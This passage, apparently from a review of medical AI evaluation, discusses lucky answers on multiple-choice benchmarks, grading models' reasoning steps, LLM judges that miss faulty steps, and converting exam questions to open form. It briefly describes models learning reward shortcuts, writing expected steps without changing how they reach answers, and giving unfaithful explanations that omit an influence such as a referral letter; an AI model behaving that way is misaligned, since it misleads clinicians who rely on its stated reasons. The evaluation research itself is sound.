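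The numbers are invented, but the 40% is plausible, since the three models that saw only the options of MedQA questions chose correctly 39% to 44% of the time. The 10% is less certain because it depends on how easy the diagnosis is to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. That student would also do well on open questions about confused elderly patients, and would fail only when the answer depended on something else, such as a subtle finding on a heart tracing. For common conditions with a typical presentation, *u* could be far above 10% even without options.

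The result also depends on how good the model is. If it reasons soundly on only 20% of questions, 38% of its right answers come from sound reasoning when it has options, and 71% when it doesn't. The example assumes that *s* is the same in both formats, which may be wrong because the models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment wrote much less without options.

Lucky answers also matter in training, because a developer who rewards a model for each right answer rewards the lucky ones equally. In the example, 21% of the rewards would go to unsound reasoning with answer options and 6% without. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, warn that such rewards can teach a model shortcuts. They built a reward that also compares the model's written steps with a chart of the evidence needed for the answer. Their small model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 31.6% on MedCase, a set of open-ended cases,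 compared with 16.8% for the original. Most of the gain came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate written explanations, and training with the new reward added about three points. Because this reward scores the written steps, it could teach a model to write the expected steps without changing how it reaches its answers.

### Grading the steps against an expert's

To find out how often right answers come with wrong steps, somebody has to read the steps. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built a benchmark for the purpose called MedThink-Bench. They chose 500 hard questions from ten existing collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models then answered the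 questions with written reasoning, and medical experts scored each explanation as

reasoning score = required steps that appear in the explanation / required steps

The experts' average reasoning scores ranged from 0.45 for Med42-70B to 0.76 for MedGemma-27B, both models with medical training. The models ranked quite differently by accuracy, with OpenAI's o3 highest at 69% and MedGemma-27B at only 38%. Across models, reasoning scores and accuracy correlated at an average of 0.44.

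Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to some wrong answers having partly valid reasoning and some right answers having flawed reasoning. They show an example of each but do not say how many there were. The scoring rule probably explains part of the mismatch too. It gives credit for each required step and deducts nothing for false ones, so a long explanation that covers many possibilities can score well even if its answer is wrong, while a short one loses marks for the steps it omits. OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning, so the experts probably judged only a short version of it.

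MedThink-Bench therefore measures completeness better than soundness. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) separates the two in its summary of other tests. About 90% of the steps that strong models write agree with established medical knowledge, but completeness is only 70% to 80%, so models often leave out a necessary step or finding. According to the survey, a model may still get a straightforward case right if it has picked up the main clues.

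Errors add up over the steps of a long explanation, such as a long differential diagnosis. If each step had a 90% chance of being correct and errors were independent, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of ten-step explanations would be free of errors.

### What the wrong answers show

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (2026), Liu, Liu and Wright examined a model's reasoning only where its answer was wrong. They ran OpenAI's o1 on the MedQA test set and traced the 63 questions it got wrong back to their original question banks. In 14 cases the benchmark had lost a figure that the question needed, and in 12 the question bank had since corrected an ambiguity. The other 37 were genuine errors, and two reviewers read the reasoning behind each one and sorted them by type.

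- **Weighing findings (11 errors).** In a 76-year-old smoker with lung cancer, o1 made too much of the patient's exposure to asbestos and too little of his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.
- **Treatment decisions (11 errors).** These included misapplied guidelines and misunderstood drug mechanisms.
- **Diagnostic reasoning (9 errors).** In one case o1 wanted to call social services for an infant with a head injury before ordering an urgent scan.
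- **Ethics and statistics (6 errors).** One involved the meaning of a *p* value.

These are mistakes of judgement more than gaps in knowledge, and doctors make similar ones. Liu and colleagues then gave the same 37 questions to three other models. The written reasoning of o3-mini shows cueing directly. On a question about a patient with an antibody deficiency, it remarked that only one option mentioned antibodies and chose that option, which was wrong.

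*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) reports a similar analysis of DeepSeek R1, which got 93 of 100 MedQA questions right. A clinician reviewed the seven errors and found that several explanations were sound almost to the end. For a patient with a blocked artery in a limb, R1 recognised the clot and the urgency and chose surgery, but skipped the blood thinner that should come first. R1's reasoning also tended to be longer when its answer was wrong, and the researchers suggest treating length as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues found no such link in a smaller model derived from R1.

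Neither study measured how often a right answer came with wrong steps, because neither examined the right answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they miss these "silent failures". Their audit of the 26 flawed questions gives some evidence that such failures exist. No response from o1 or o3-mini mentioned a missing figure or an ambiguous question, and responses from the later GPT-5.2 Pro did so for only six of the 26. A model that writes a confident explanation for a question that can't be answered as printed will sometimes pick the keyed option, and its explanation will then appear correct.

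### How often right answers come with faulty reasoning

The most quoted figure comes from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could identify rheumatoid arthritis in patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. The best set-up was right about 95% of the time, but specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

The second figure comes from explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. The specialists labelled each explanation correct, slightly flawed or seriously flawed. The clearest result is from a set-up in which the models could look up records of earlier patients. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both diagnosed all ten patients correctly, but the specialists labelled only four of each model's ten explanations correct. Six flawed out of ten is consistent with a true rate of flawed explanations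 anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Both models are now old. The published prompts also told the models to state the diagnosis and write nothing else, which may be one reason the explanations were poor.

A right answer also reveals least on a yes-or-no question, since unsound reasoning succeeds about half the time. But luck is unlikely to explain this result. If a model had really decided by the reasoning in its six flawed explanations, and each had an even chance of reaching the right diagnosis, all six would have been right only once in 64 tries. Yet both models got all six right. The models probably used something better than the reasoning they reported, such as a resemblance to earlier patients in the records. If so, the specialists found bad explanations of fairly good diagnoses, which is still a problem for a doctor who reads the explanations.

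*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* covers a much larger and more recent set of right answers, 238 that GPT-5.2 gave on Spanish examinations for specialist training in the health professions. Here, though, language models judged the explanations, and no clinician checked their labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus labelled every explanation and, on the doctors' examination, found clinical reasoning more often than recall. Claude Sonnet labelled 236 of the same explanations. The two models agreed fairly well on the kind of reasoning (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on whether it was faithful (0.42). The faithfulness labels are especially doubtful because a judge that sees only the text cannot see what the computation relied on.

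Nobody has yet had clinicians read a large sample of a current model's reasoning to measure how often it reaches right answers by wrong steps. The evidence indicates that this happens sometimes, and perhaps more often than not for older models in one disease.

Clinicians can also disagree about the quality of a model's reasoning. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the explanations that models gave when predicting hospital deaths and readmissions. The average ratings were mostly good, but agreement between the clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.79, depending on the task and on what they were rating. Agreement was lowest on the quality and completeness of the reasoning behind predictions of death.

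### Whether a machine can find the faulty step

Zhou and colleagues' experts needed about 62 hours to assess the explanations on MedThink-Bench, while the language model GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. When GPT-4o-mini could compare the explanations with the physicians' list of steps, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, and it ranked the twelve models almost as the experts had. Without the list, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and it scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, including the one the experts scored at 0.45.

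Scores also depend on the judge. Three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89 to explanations that large models scored at about 0.53, even though the small models had the physicians' steps.

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, used open-ended cases from real practice to test judges that have no reference steps. Their benchmark, UroReason, contains 40 cases from children's urology. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next step for each patient and explained why. The researchers split the explanations into 305 segments, and two physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience, labelled every segment. They marked 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, meaning vague, incomplete or only partly true.

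One patient had had testicular pain and had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum. The model correctly described the veins and noted that nothing pointed to an emergency, then concluded that no further imaging was necessary. Although each sentence followed smoothly from the one before, the physician marked the conclusion as wrong because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the growth of the testis.

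Kohli and colleagues classed the incorrect and uncertain segments, 145 in all, as faulty and asked several models to find them. The last column of the table is derived from the other two and shows how far a judge's approval can be trusted.

| Judge | Correct segments accepted (of 160) | Faulty segments caught (of 145) | Share of accepted segments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 43% | 62% |
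| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 41% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 21% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 15% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 96% | 4% | 52% |

Since 52% of all segments were correct, a segment approved by Qwen3-30B was no more likely to be correct than the average segment, and approval from the best judges raised that chance by only about ten percentage points. Some of the misses may have occurred because physicians could mark a segment uncertain, while the judges had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". A judge might reasonably accept a vague statement that a physician had marked uncertain. But a judge that caught all 74 incorrect segments and accepted every uncertain one would have scored 51%, and none of the judges scored that high.

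Kohli and colleagues instead have a model judge only whether one statement supports another, and use an ordinary program to check that each statement traces back to the facts of the case. The best version caught 64% of the faulty segments but also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. About 62% of the segments it accepted were correct, no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own. The method also cannot detect a false medical claim if the rest of the explanation follows from it.

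These results are limited because the explanations came from a very small model, so the proportion of faulty segments is weak evidence about the best current models. Most of the judges were also light or open models, and a stronger judge may do better. The agreement with MedThink-Bench is harder to dismiss, since in both experiments language models accepted too much faulty reasoning when they had no expert's steps to compare it against.

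Faulty reasoning seems hard to detect partly because it reads fluently. Nananukul and Kejriwal show the explanations that two Qwen models, one small and one large, gave for the same MedMCQA question. Both are confident and about equally long, but they differ on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer. The researchers say that most wrong answers in their experiment were likewise orderly arguments from a false premise, an error that a judge can find only by knowing the relevant fact.

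### The objection from expert recognition

Experienced doctors often do not reason in steps. Moëll and colleagues summarise the usual account, in which doctors switch between fast, intuitive pattern recognition and slow analysis. With experience, they rely less on deduction and more on "illness scripts", organised memories of how each disease presents. A rheumatologist may see the swollen toe and think of gout before the patient has finished speaking.

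A benchmark that grades steps could therefore penalise competence, and would tend to favour whoever explains their reasoning in full. If the rheumatologist wrote "gout, because of the crystals", MedThink-Bench's formula would give no credit for the unwritten steps. Decision models, which write nothing, would score zero however well they did on MedQA.

This is a better objection to grading completeness than to grading errors. A doctor who skips steps has made no mistake, but one who writes that pseudogout produces needle-shaped crystals has, even if the diagnosis came quickly. A fair grader would deduct marks for false or contradictory statements but not for brevity. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) partly does this. It requires each inference to be clinically defensible given the evidence at that point, but not to follow by strict logic.

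Recognition also has to be tested before it can be trusted. Doctors who recognise gout at a glance have usually seen many swollen toes and learned later which ones were infected, whereas a model's recognition comes from text, where typical presentations are probably over-represented. One can test it without reading any steps, by changing the finding that determines the correct answer and checking that the model's answer changes accordingly. The student who had memorised the rule about delirium would fail such a test. Asking for a checkable answer at each stage of a case would also expose some wrong steps.

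### The reply from the reader's side

Even if a model's recognition is excellent, a doctor who acts on its advice has to be able to check that advice. Sim and Chen argue that when a model gives its reasons, a clinician who disagrees can find out where their reasoning differs. For example, if the model diagnoses gout and the doctor suspects infection, the diagnosis alone gives the doctor nothing to check. But if the model adds that the joint fluid contained crystals and no bacteria, the doctor can look at the laboratory report.

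This reply does not depend on faithfulness. A reason can be true and sufficient even if it played no part in the computation, just as a proof is valid however its author came to believe the theorem. Rheumatologists also often work out their reasons after recognising the disease. When someone checks advice about one patient, the written reasons mainly need to be true, relevant and complete enough to support the conclusion. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will do on the next patient, because the computation will produce that answer too.

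But checking the reasoning works only if the reader can spot a false step, and a busy doctor may not have time to read it. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that reasoning traces can give a false sense of reliability. A patient reading the same explanation has even less knowledge to check it against.

Unfaithful reasons also leave out influences that the doctor would want to know about. Suppose a family doctor refers the man with the painful toe to hospital with a letter that suggests cellulitis. The letter works much like the hints in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment. A model that reads it might adopt the suggestion and explain the diagnosis by the redness, heat and swelling, all of which are present, without mentioning the letter. The hospital doctor would then mistake the family doctor's opinion for an independent second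 one.

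## What makes the answer to an open medical question checkable

The critics propose open questions that a machine can still mark. This works only if a grader with one short reference answer can tell whether any written answer is right. The gout question nearly meets this requirement once its options are removed, but many other examination questions do not. Physicians at the NBME gave up on 29 of 100 converted licensing questions after reading students' written answers.

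### Six conditions

The answer to an open question is checkable if the question and its reference answer meet six conditions.

1. Only one answer is correct.
2. The question settles how detailed the answer should be.
3. The acceptable ways of writing the answer form a short, closed list.
4. The lead-in tells the candidate what kind of answer to give, such as a disease, a drug or a test.
5. The reference answer is still the best one when nobody can see the options.
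6. Guidelines are unlikely to change the answer soon.

The gout question does well on all six. "Gout", "gouty arthritis", "podagra" (gout of the big toe) and "urate crystal arthritis" cover nearly every answer a competent person would write, and needle-shaped crystals will still indicate gout in ten years. Its weakest point is the level of detail. Mee and colleagues note that even "What is the most likely diagnosis?" leaves the student to decide how specific to be. "Arthritis" is too vague for this patient, while "gout brought on by a diuretic" is more specific than the reference answer.

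The NBME question whose key was "No further testing is indicated" is much harder to check in open-ended form. Its lead-in, "What is the most appropriate next step in diagnosis?", calls for a diagnostic step, but the correct answer is that none is needed. A student who agrees that the tests are complete might write "start treatment", "reassure the patient" or "see her again in six months". The first two imply the reference answer and the last may or may not, so no fixed list of synonyms can cover every correct answer.

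Removing the options changes this question too. A student who only had to judge that "no further testing" was better than four particular tests must now compare it with every possible test, and a cheap, harmless one might well be defensible.

The answer may also go out of date, because guideline committees often revise their advice on who needs a test. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, lowered the recommended starting age for bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45 for people at average risk. If an older question asks about a healthy 47-year-old and its key is "no screening yet", that key is now wrong.

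The physicians still counted this question as fair and kept it among the 71 they scored. A different lead-in might have fixed it: "Does this patient need another test before treatment? If so, name it. If not, write 'none'." This meets the condition about the kind of answer, but it hints that "none" may be right, which restores part of the option list. Using the same lead-in for every question about tests in the benchmark would remove the hint, because "none" would then be no more likely in one question than in another.

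### Five formats for the answer

A checkable answer need not be a single phrase. The table shows how five formats might apply to the man with the painful toe.

| Format | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | What is the most likely diagnosis? | Gout |
| Number with a tolerance | What is his creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) by the Cockcroft-Gault formula? | 79 mL/min, within 5% |
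| Complete set | Which of these raise uric acid: hydrochlorothiazide, low-dose aspirin, losartan, allopurinol? | Hydrochlorothiazide and low-dose aspirin |
| Ranked list | Before any test, list the likeliest diagnoses in order. | Gout, with more credit the higher it stands |
| Staged case | Which test would separate gout from infection? Then, given the result, what is the diagnosis? Then, if his kidneys are failing, which common class of painkillers should he avoid? | Joint fluid analysis; gout; non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs |

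Questions converted from multiple choice usually ask for a short phrase, because examiners can take the reference answer straight from the answer key. A short phrase shows only which answer the model put first. The main difficulty is marking, since the grader has to recognise synonyms.

**Number with a tolerance.** Xiao and colleagues point out that a number, such as a drug dose, is easier to verify than free text. A program can do the comparison, but the examiner has to choose the tolerance. The Cockcroft-Gault formula for kidney function in men is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine). For a 61-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, it gives 79, and a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 75 to 83. A newer formula, CKD-EPI, gives about 86 for the same man. The lead-in has to name the formula, because otherwise a model that used CKD-EPI would lose the mark for a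 choice many kidney specialists would defend. A 10% tolerance would accept both results, but also some arithmetic mistakes. A correct number shows that the model found the right values in the case and used them properly, but few clinical decisions can be tested this way.

Some questions require a **complete set** of answers, so the candidate has to pick every correct item and no incorrect one. In *Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions*, Ran, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,644 questions from China's entrance examination for postgraduate clinical medicine. The models got 96.75% of the questions with one correct option right, but only 84.23% of the 300 questions that could have several.

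Most of that gap seems to come from the all-or-nothing scoring. On questions with several correct options, the models missed 3.57% of the correct options and chose 6.69% of the incorrect ones. These questions averaged 2.79 correct options and 1.21 incorrect ones. A model that made such errors independently would get 83% of the questions entirely right (0.9643^2.79 × 0.9331^1.21), which is close to the actual score. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the models knew less about these questions.

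The format shows whether a model tends to add wrong items or miss right ones, which a short phrase cannot. These models were about twice as likely to add a wrong item as to miss a right one, given equal opportunity for each error. In a prescription, the first error would give the patient an unneeded drug, and the second would leave out a needed one. But the candidate still sees a list, which can cue the answer. Without the list, the question about uric acid would become "Name the drugs that raise uric acid," and examiners would struggle to decide when an answer was complete.

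**Ranked list.** In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranked lists and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, a measure from research on search engines. A list scores 1/*r* if the correct answer is in position *r*, and zero if the answer is missing. In the earlier example with four models and the gout patient, the model that put infection at 48% and gout at 45% would score 0.5 instead of zero.

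Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49.2% on open questions from four benchmarks when it gave one answer. When it gave a list, usually of three or four items, the list included the correct answer 68.5% of the time, and the mean reciprocal rank was 58.9%. The correct answer therefore came first on at least 2 × 58.9 − 68.5 = 49.3% of the questions, about as often as when the model gave a single answer. Most of the 19-point gain came from correct answers ranked second or lower.

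Lists are easy to pad. MedGemma-4B's lists averaged 95 items, so examiners need to cap the length or deduct marks for extra items. A ranked list also shows the order of the diagnoses but not their probabilities. Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge that the top diagnosis may have a probability of 50% and the rest much lower ones. The list would look the same if the probabilities were nearly equal.

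A staged case can show where a model goes wrong. One model may fail to suggest joint fluid analysis but recognise gout from the crystals, while another does the reverse. A single question asking for the diagnosis from the crystals would miss the first model's weakness. This format also takes the most work to write, because the answer at every stage has to meet the six conditions, and the early stages tend to be "next step" questions, which meet them least often. The later stages also reveal earlier answers. For example, a report of crystals in the joint fluid shows that the fluid was analysed, so the program has to collect each answer before it shows the next part.

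### Converting an examination question

Writing new questions is slow, so most developers start from multiple-choice ones. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known procedure in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They needed checkable questions to train a medical model, so they took 192,000 questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA and reduced them to 40,000 in three steps.

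1. They removed questions that three small models all answered correctly, and also very short ones, to keep those that call for reasoning.
2. They removed questions that ask for an incorrect option or have several correct answers. GPT-4o then read the rest and rejected any whose answer seemed ambiguous or that it could not easily turn into an open question.
3. GPT-4o rewrote each remaining question without options and supplied a short reference answer.

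The difficulty filter raises the share of faulty questions, because models fail those too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key or two defensible answers. If the three small models all answer half of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 475 of them. It removes hardly any of the faulty ones, because the models match the key on those only by luck. About 49 of the remaining 524 questions are then faulty, up from 5% to 9%, and the uniqueness filter has to catch them.

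A question can pass all three steps and still be hard to mark, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. A 51-year-old man has an enlarged, weakened heart, and his heart tracing shows an irregular rhythm without the small waves that normally come before each beat. The question asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". The tracing shows atrial fibrillation, which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia, and a good doctor would probably give that as the answer. A candidate choosing from a list would see that the broader term covers atrial fibrillation, but a grader who has only the reference has to decide whether the narrower answer counts.

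*Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs* (Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, simpler conversion, which made MedQA-Open by deleting the options and rewording the lead-in. In its example, a man develops muscle cramps and weakness after four weeks on hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. The original question asks which of four drugs would most likely have prevented this, and the correct answer is eplerenone. The open version asks "which medication" instead.

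A doctor can work out that the diuretic has lowered the man's potassium and that eplerenone would have kept it up. But spironolactone, amiloride or potassium tablets would have done so too, and none of them was among the original answer choices. The open version also still mentions a heart tracing that isn't included, although the cramps and the diuretic are enough to reach the answer.

There are two ways to repair a question like this. Narrowing it, for example to "Which potassium-sparing diuretic", leaves fewer answers but reveals that potassium is the problem, and working that out was the step that required reasoning. Widening the reference answer to "any drug that would have kept his potassium up" is probably better for a test of reasoning because it preserves that step, but it takes more work, since someone with medical knowledge has to decide which drugs qualify.

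Instead of scoring responses against a fixed key, Nachane and colleagues asked eight final-year medical students whether they agreed with each one. With the researchers' preferred prompt, the students agreed with 83% of the answers that Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, gave to 500 open questions. The same model scored 40.6% on the multiple-choice version of the test. Removing the options is very unlikely to have doubled the model's accuracy. The students probably accepted answers that didn't match the key, and they were also judging the reasoning. Their ratings may be fair, but they aren't comparable to a score against a fixed key.

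In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to screen out both easy and ambiguous questions. DeepSeek-V3 first rejected questions that had no unique answer. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each remaining question up to 16 times, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the attempts from 1 to 5. Lu and colleagues dropped questions that R1 got fully right within about three tries. They also dropped those on which it never scored above 2, which they called "excessively ambiguous", and kept 10,521 questions.

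This filter does not distinguish ambiguous questions from those that are too hard for R1. That does little harm in training, but in a benchmark it would remove the questions that could show a newer model to be better than R1. The filter also fails to remove most ambiguous questions. If a question has four equally good answers and R1 gives the keyed one on a quarter of its tries, the chance that none of 16 tries gives the keyed answer is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, so the filter almost always keeps the question.

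In the Polish study, Lasik and colleagues used search patterns to find questions that a candidate could answer from the text alone, and they applied the strictest rules to the open format. This method takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it can only detect badly formed sentences. When six medical experts later marked 1,200 answers to open questions that had passed the filter, they threw out 167 (14%) because the question itself was unclear, invalid or out of date.

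Some filters reject too many questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models with checkable rewards, describes one that rejects any question containing "Which of the following". Applied literally, it would discard the gout question and much of MedQA, although an editor can fix that lead-in by changing a few words.

A question writer can also avoid the conversion. *PathOPEN* (2026) is a set of questions about images of diseased tissue. Its pathologists wrote multiple-choice questions that would still make sense when a program removed the options. To do this, they left out phrases such as "Which of the following" and kept each option to four to six words. They also wrote separate open questions whose answers had to include the diagnostic reasoning and run to at least 15 to 20 words. Those answers show more of how a pathologist thinks, but candidates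 could phrase them in too many ways for the simple right-or-wrong check.

### Why physicians rejected 29% and a filter 1%

Different teams have reached very different conclusions about how many questions survive without their options.

| Who decided | Questions | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three physicians (Mee and colleagues) | 100 from the US licensing examination | 29 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (Taveekitworachai and colleagues) | 1,273 from MedQA | 40 | 3.1% |
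| GPT-4.1 (Cocchieri and colleagues) | 1,273 from MedQA | 14 | 1.1% |
| Makers of OpenMedQA | 1,273 from MedQA | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (Taveekitworachai and colleagues) | 6,150 from MedMCQA | 3,970 | 65% |

The OpenMedQA figure comes from *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024), which rejected only one question, because it needed an image. One is surely too few, since Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions that may refer to a missing picture.

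The physicians' figure also understates the loss. Six more of the NBME's questions performed too poorly statistically for use in a real examination, which leaves 65 of the original 100. All 100 had passed pretesting and editing as multiple-choice questions, so the conversion made the other 35 unsuitable.

The gap between 29% and 1% is too large to be chance, since the physicians' result on 100 questions is consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 39%. The mix of questions explains some of the gap. The NBME's questions all concerned patient care, while MedQA also contains basic-science questions with narrow answers, such as the one about the SOD1 mutation. But even if half of MedQA were unambiguous questions of that kind and the other half resembled the NBME's, a careful reader would reject about 185 of the 1,273 questions, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected 14.

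A better explanation is that the physicians and the automatic filters had different evidence. The physicians read a sample of the students' written answers to each question. If the original options for "the best next step in diagnosis" were five blood tests, but students wrote down scans, biopsies and referrals, the physicians could see that several answers were defensible. Automatic filters have only the question, the options and the key, and a question tends to look unambiguous when the answer is given with it.

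The filters also seem to select questions more by their form than by their medical content. The filter that kept 97% of MedQA rejected 65% of MedMCQA, where many questions are unfinished sentences or ask which statement is true. MedQA's long, well-written cases mostly pass such a filter, so their clinical ambiguity remains after filtering.

The physicians' standard was also stricter. They asked whether it was fair to mark a student on the question and whether they could write a workable marking scheme for it, while GPT-4.1 only had to judge whether the question was answerable. GPT-4.1 could also rewrite a vague lead-in, whereas the NBME's editors had changed each lead-in as little as possible. Some of the questions that GPT-4.1 kept may therefore be sound because it improved them. The prompt that Taveekitworachai and colleagues used invited the model to add clarifying information while it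 could see the correct answer, so it could easily slip part of the answer into the question.

Some MedQA questions appear to have more than one valid answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues re-marked one model's ranked lists of answers to 1,149 of the questions, using expert annotations that list every valid answer. On 43 questions, a list that had scored nothing contained a valid answer. Of the 233 lists that were right under the original key, 100 contained only some of the valid answers, so those questions must have more than one. The other 133 contained all the valid answers, and 55 of these were for questions with more than one. By these annotations, at least 155 questions, or 13%, have several valid answers. The figure could be too high if a single expert's approval was enough to make an answer valid, but it is probably too low in another way, because it leaves out most of the questions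 that the model got wrong.

### What ambiguity does to the scores

Let *q* be the share of ambiguous questions, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and *b* the chance that its answer to an ambiguous question happens to match the key. Then

score = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

Suppose a model gets 90% of the clear questions right and matches the answer key on 40% of the ambiguous ones. If 1% of the questions are ambiguous, it scores 89.5%. If 29% are, it scores 75.5%. The 14-point drop looks like the effect of removing the answer options, although the model knows just as much in both cases.

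*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) studies how mentions of a patient's sexuality or religion affect medical answers. Testoni and Calixto had GPT-5-mini turn MedQA questions into open ones, then reviewed the results by hand to make sure the intent had survived. GPT-5.1 scored 89.21% with options and 69.25% on the open questions. If only 1% of these questions were ambiguous, ambiguity could explain at most about one point of that drop. If 29% were, it could explain the whole 20 points, provided the model matched the key on about a fifth of the ambiguous questions. We can't tell from the review which percentage is closer, because a question can keep its meaning and still have several defensible answers once the options are removed. Testoni and Calixto warn that comparing open answers with the original key can deny credit to plausible alternatives.

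Ambiguity cannot fully explain why people score lower without options, because students scored 15 points lower without them even on the 71 questions that the physicians had approved. How much options truly help models depends on how often the questions are ambiguous, which nobody has measured with the physicians' method. Researchers could measure this by collecting several strong models' answers to each converted MedQA question and asking doctors whether more than one is defensible.

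### Which questions disappear

Conversion removes some kinds of question far more often than others.

| Kind of question | Who rejects it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the exception, or for the least likely option | Chen and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model | Seldom possible, since countless things are not a cause of gout |
| Has options that refer to each other, such as "A and C are correct" | *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), on 4,958 Arabic questions | Ask for the complete set, as Lasik and colleagues do |
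| Needs a missing picture or heart tracing | *KMed-31B Technical Report* | Supply the picture |
| Asks which statement "best describes" something | *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* | Ask for the single fact behind the correct statement |
| Asks for the next step without saying what kind of step | The NBME's physicians | Narrow the lead-in, or accept several answers |

Losing most of these questions does little harm to a test of clinical reasoning. A question like "All of the following are causes of gout except" mainly tests memory, and doctors don't work that way. A question that depends on a missing picture is unfair whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended.

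Losing questions about the next step is more serious, because choosing tests and treatments is a large part of clinical reasoning. Mee and colleagues do not say how many of the 29 rejected questions asked about the next step, but their example of an ambiguous question does, and they say that such questions need more interpretation than questions about the diagnosis. A doctor deciding what to do next often has several reasonable choices, and a uniqueness filter removes those cases. Stricter filtering therefore leaves a larger share of questions that ask for a diagnosis when the patient's tests are already complete.

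At least 70% of the 40,000 questions that Chen and colleagues kept must have come from MedMCQA, where most questions ask for a single fact. MedQA has fewer than 11,500 American questions outside its test set, so it would have supplied less than 30% even if all of them had passed the filters. Removing very short questions will have kept the more complex MedMCQA questions, but a large collection of checkable medical questions can still consist mostly of recall. A score on it would then be a poor measure of reasoning, with or without answer options.

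The remaining questions still require some reasoning. To name the disease in a good vignette, a candidate has to interpret the findings and weigh one diagnosis against another without a list of options to help. But the choice of tests and treatment is probably under-represented, and including it requires longer lists of accepted answers.

Developers could also leave those questions in their original form. Mee and colleagues suggest that the two formats may partly complement each other, since each suits some subjects better than others. A benchmark could use open questions for the diagnosis and multiple-choice questions for the next step, where the options show what kind of step the examiners have in mind. The scores on the two parts would not be comparable, so developers would have to report them separately.

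## Deciding whether a written answer matches the reference

Even when a question meets all six conditions, models seldom answer in the examiners' exact words, so a grader has to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this called answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. One model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model compares that answer with the reference.

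Matching an answer to the reference is a narrower task than judging whether the answer is correct. The grader only needs to know whether two phrases mean the same thing in the context of the question, not which answers to the question are right. Both methods give the same verdict when a question has one right answer, but when it has several, matching rejects the right answers that the examiners did not write down.

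Matching an answer to a reference is also easier than grading it without one. When Chandak and colleagues had strong models grade answers without a reference, more than 80% of the models' grading errors came from accepting wrong answers.

### Six answers to one question

The heart question from Chen and colleagues raises most of the difficulties. It asks why a 51-year-old man's heart has weakened, and the reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a long-lasting fast rhythm that starts above the main pumping chambers. A heart that beats too fast for months can weaken.

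A model might write "chronic SVT", the usual abbreviation. A doctor would readily accept this, but a grader would still need to check the question, because SVT can also mean superficial vein thrombosis, a clot in a vein near the skin.

The answer "atrial fibrillation" is narrower than the reference. The grading prompt that Chandak and colleagues wrote requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues also accept more specific terms in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). But a grader might not see atrial fibrillation as more specific, because many doctors use "supraventricular tachycardia" only for other fast rhythms, and atrial fibrillation isn't always fast or long-lasting. In this case, the tracing shows atrial fibrillation, and only a lasting,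 fast rhythm would explain the weak heart. The answer should therefore count, and it describes the patient better than the reference does.

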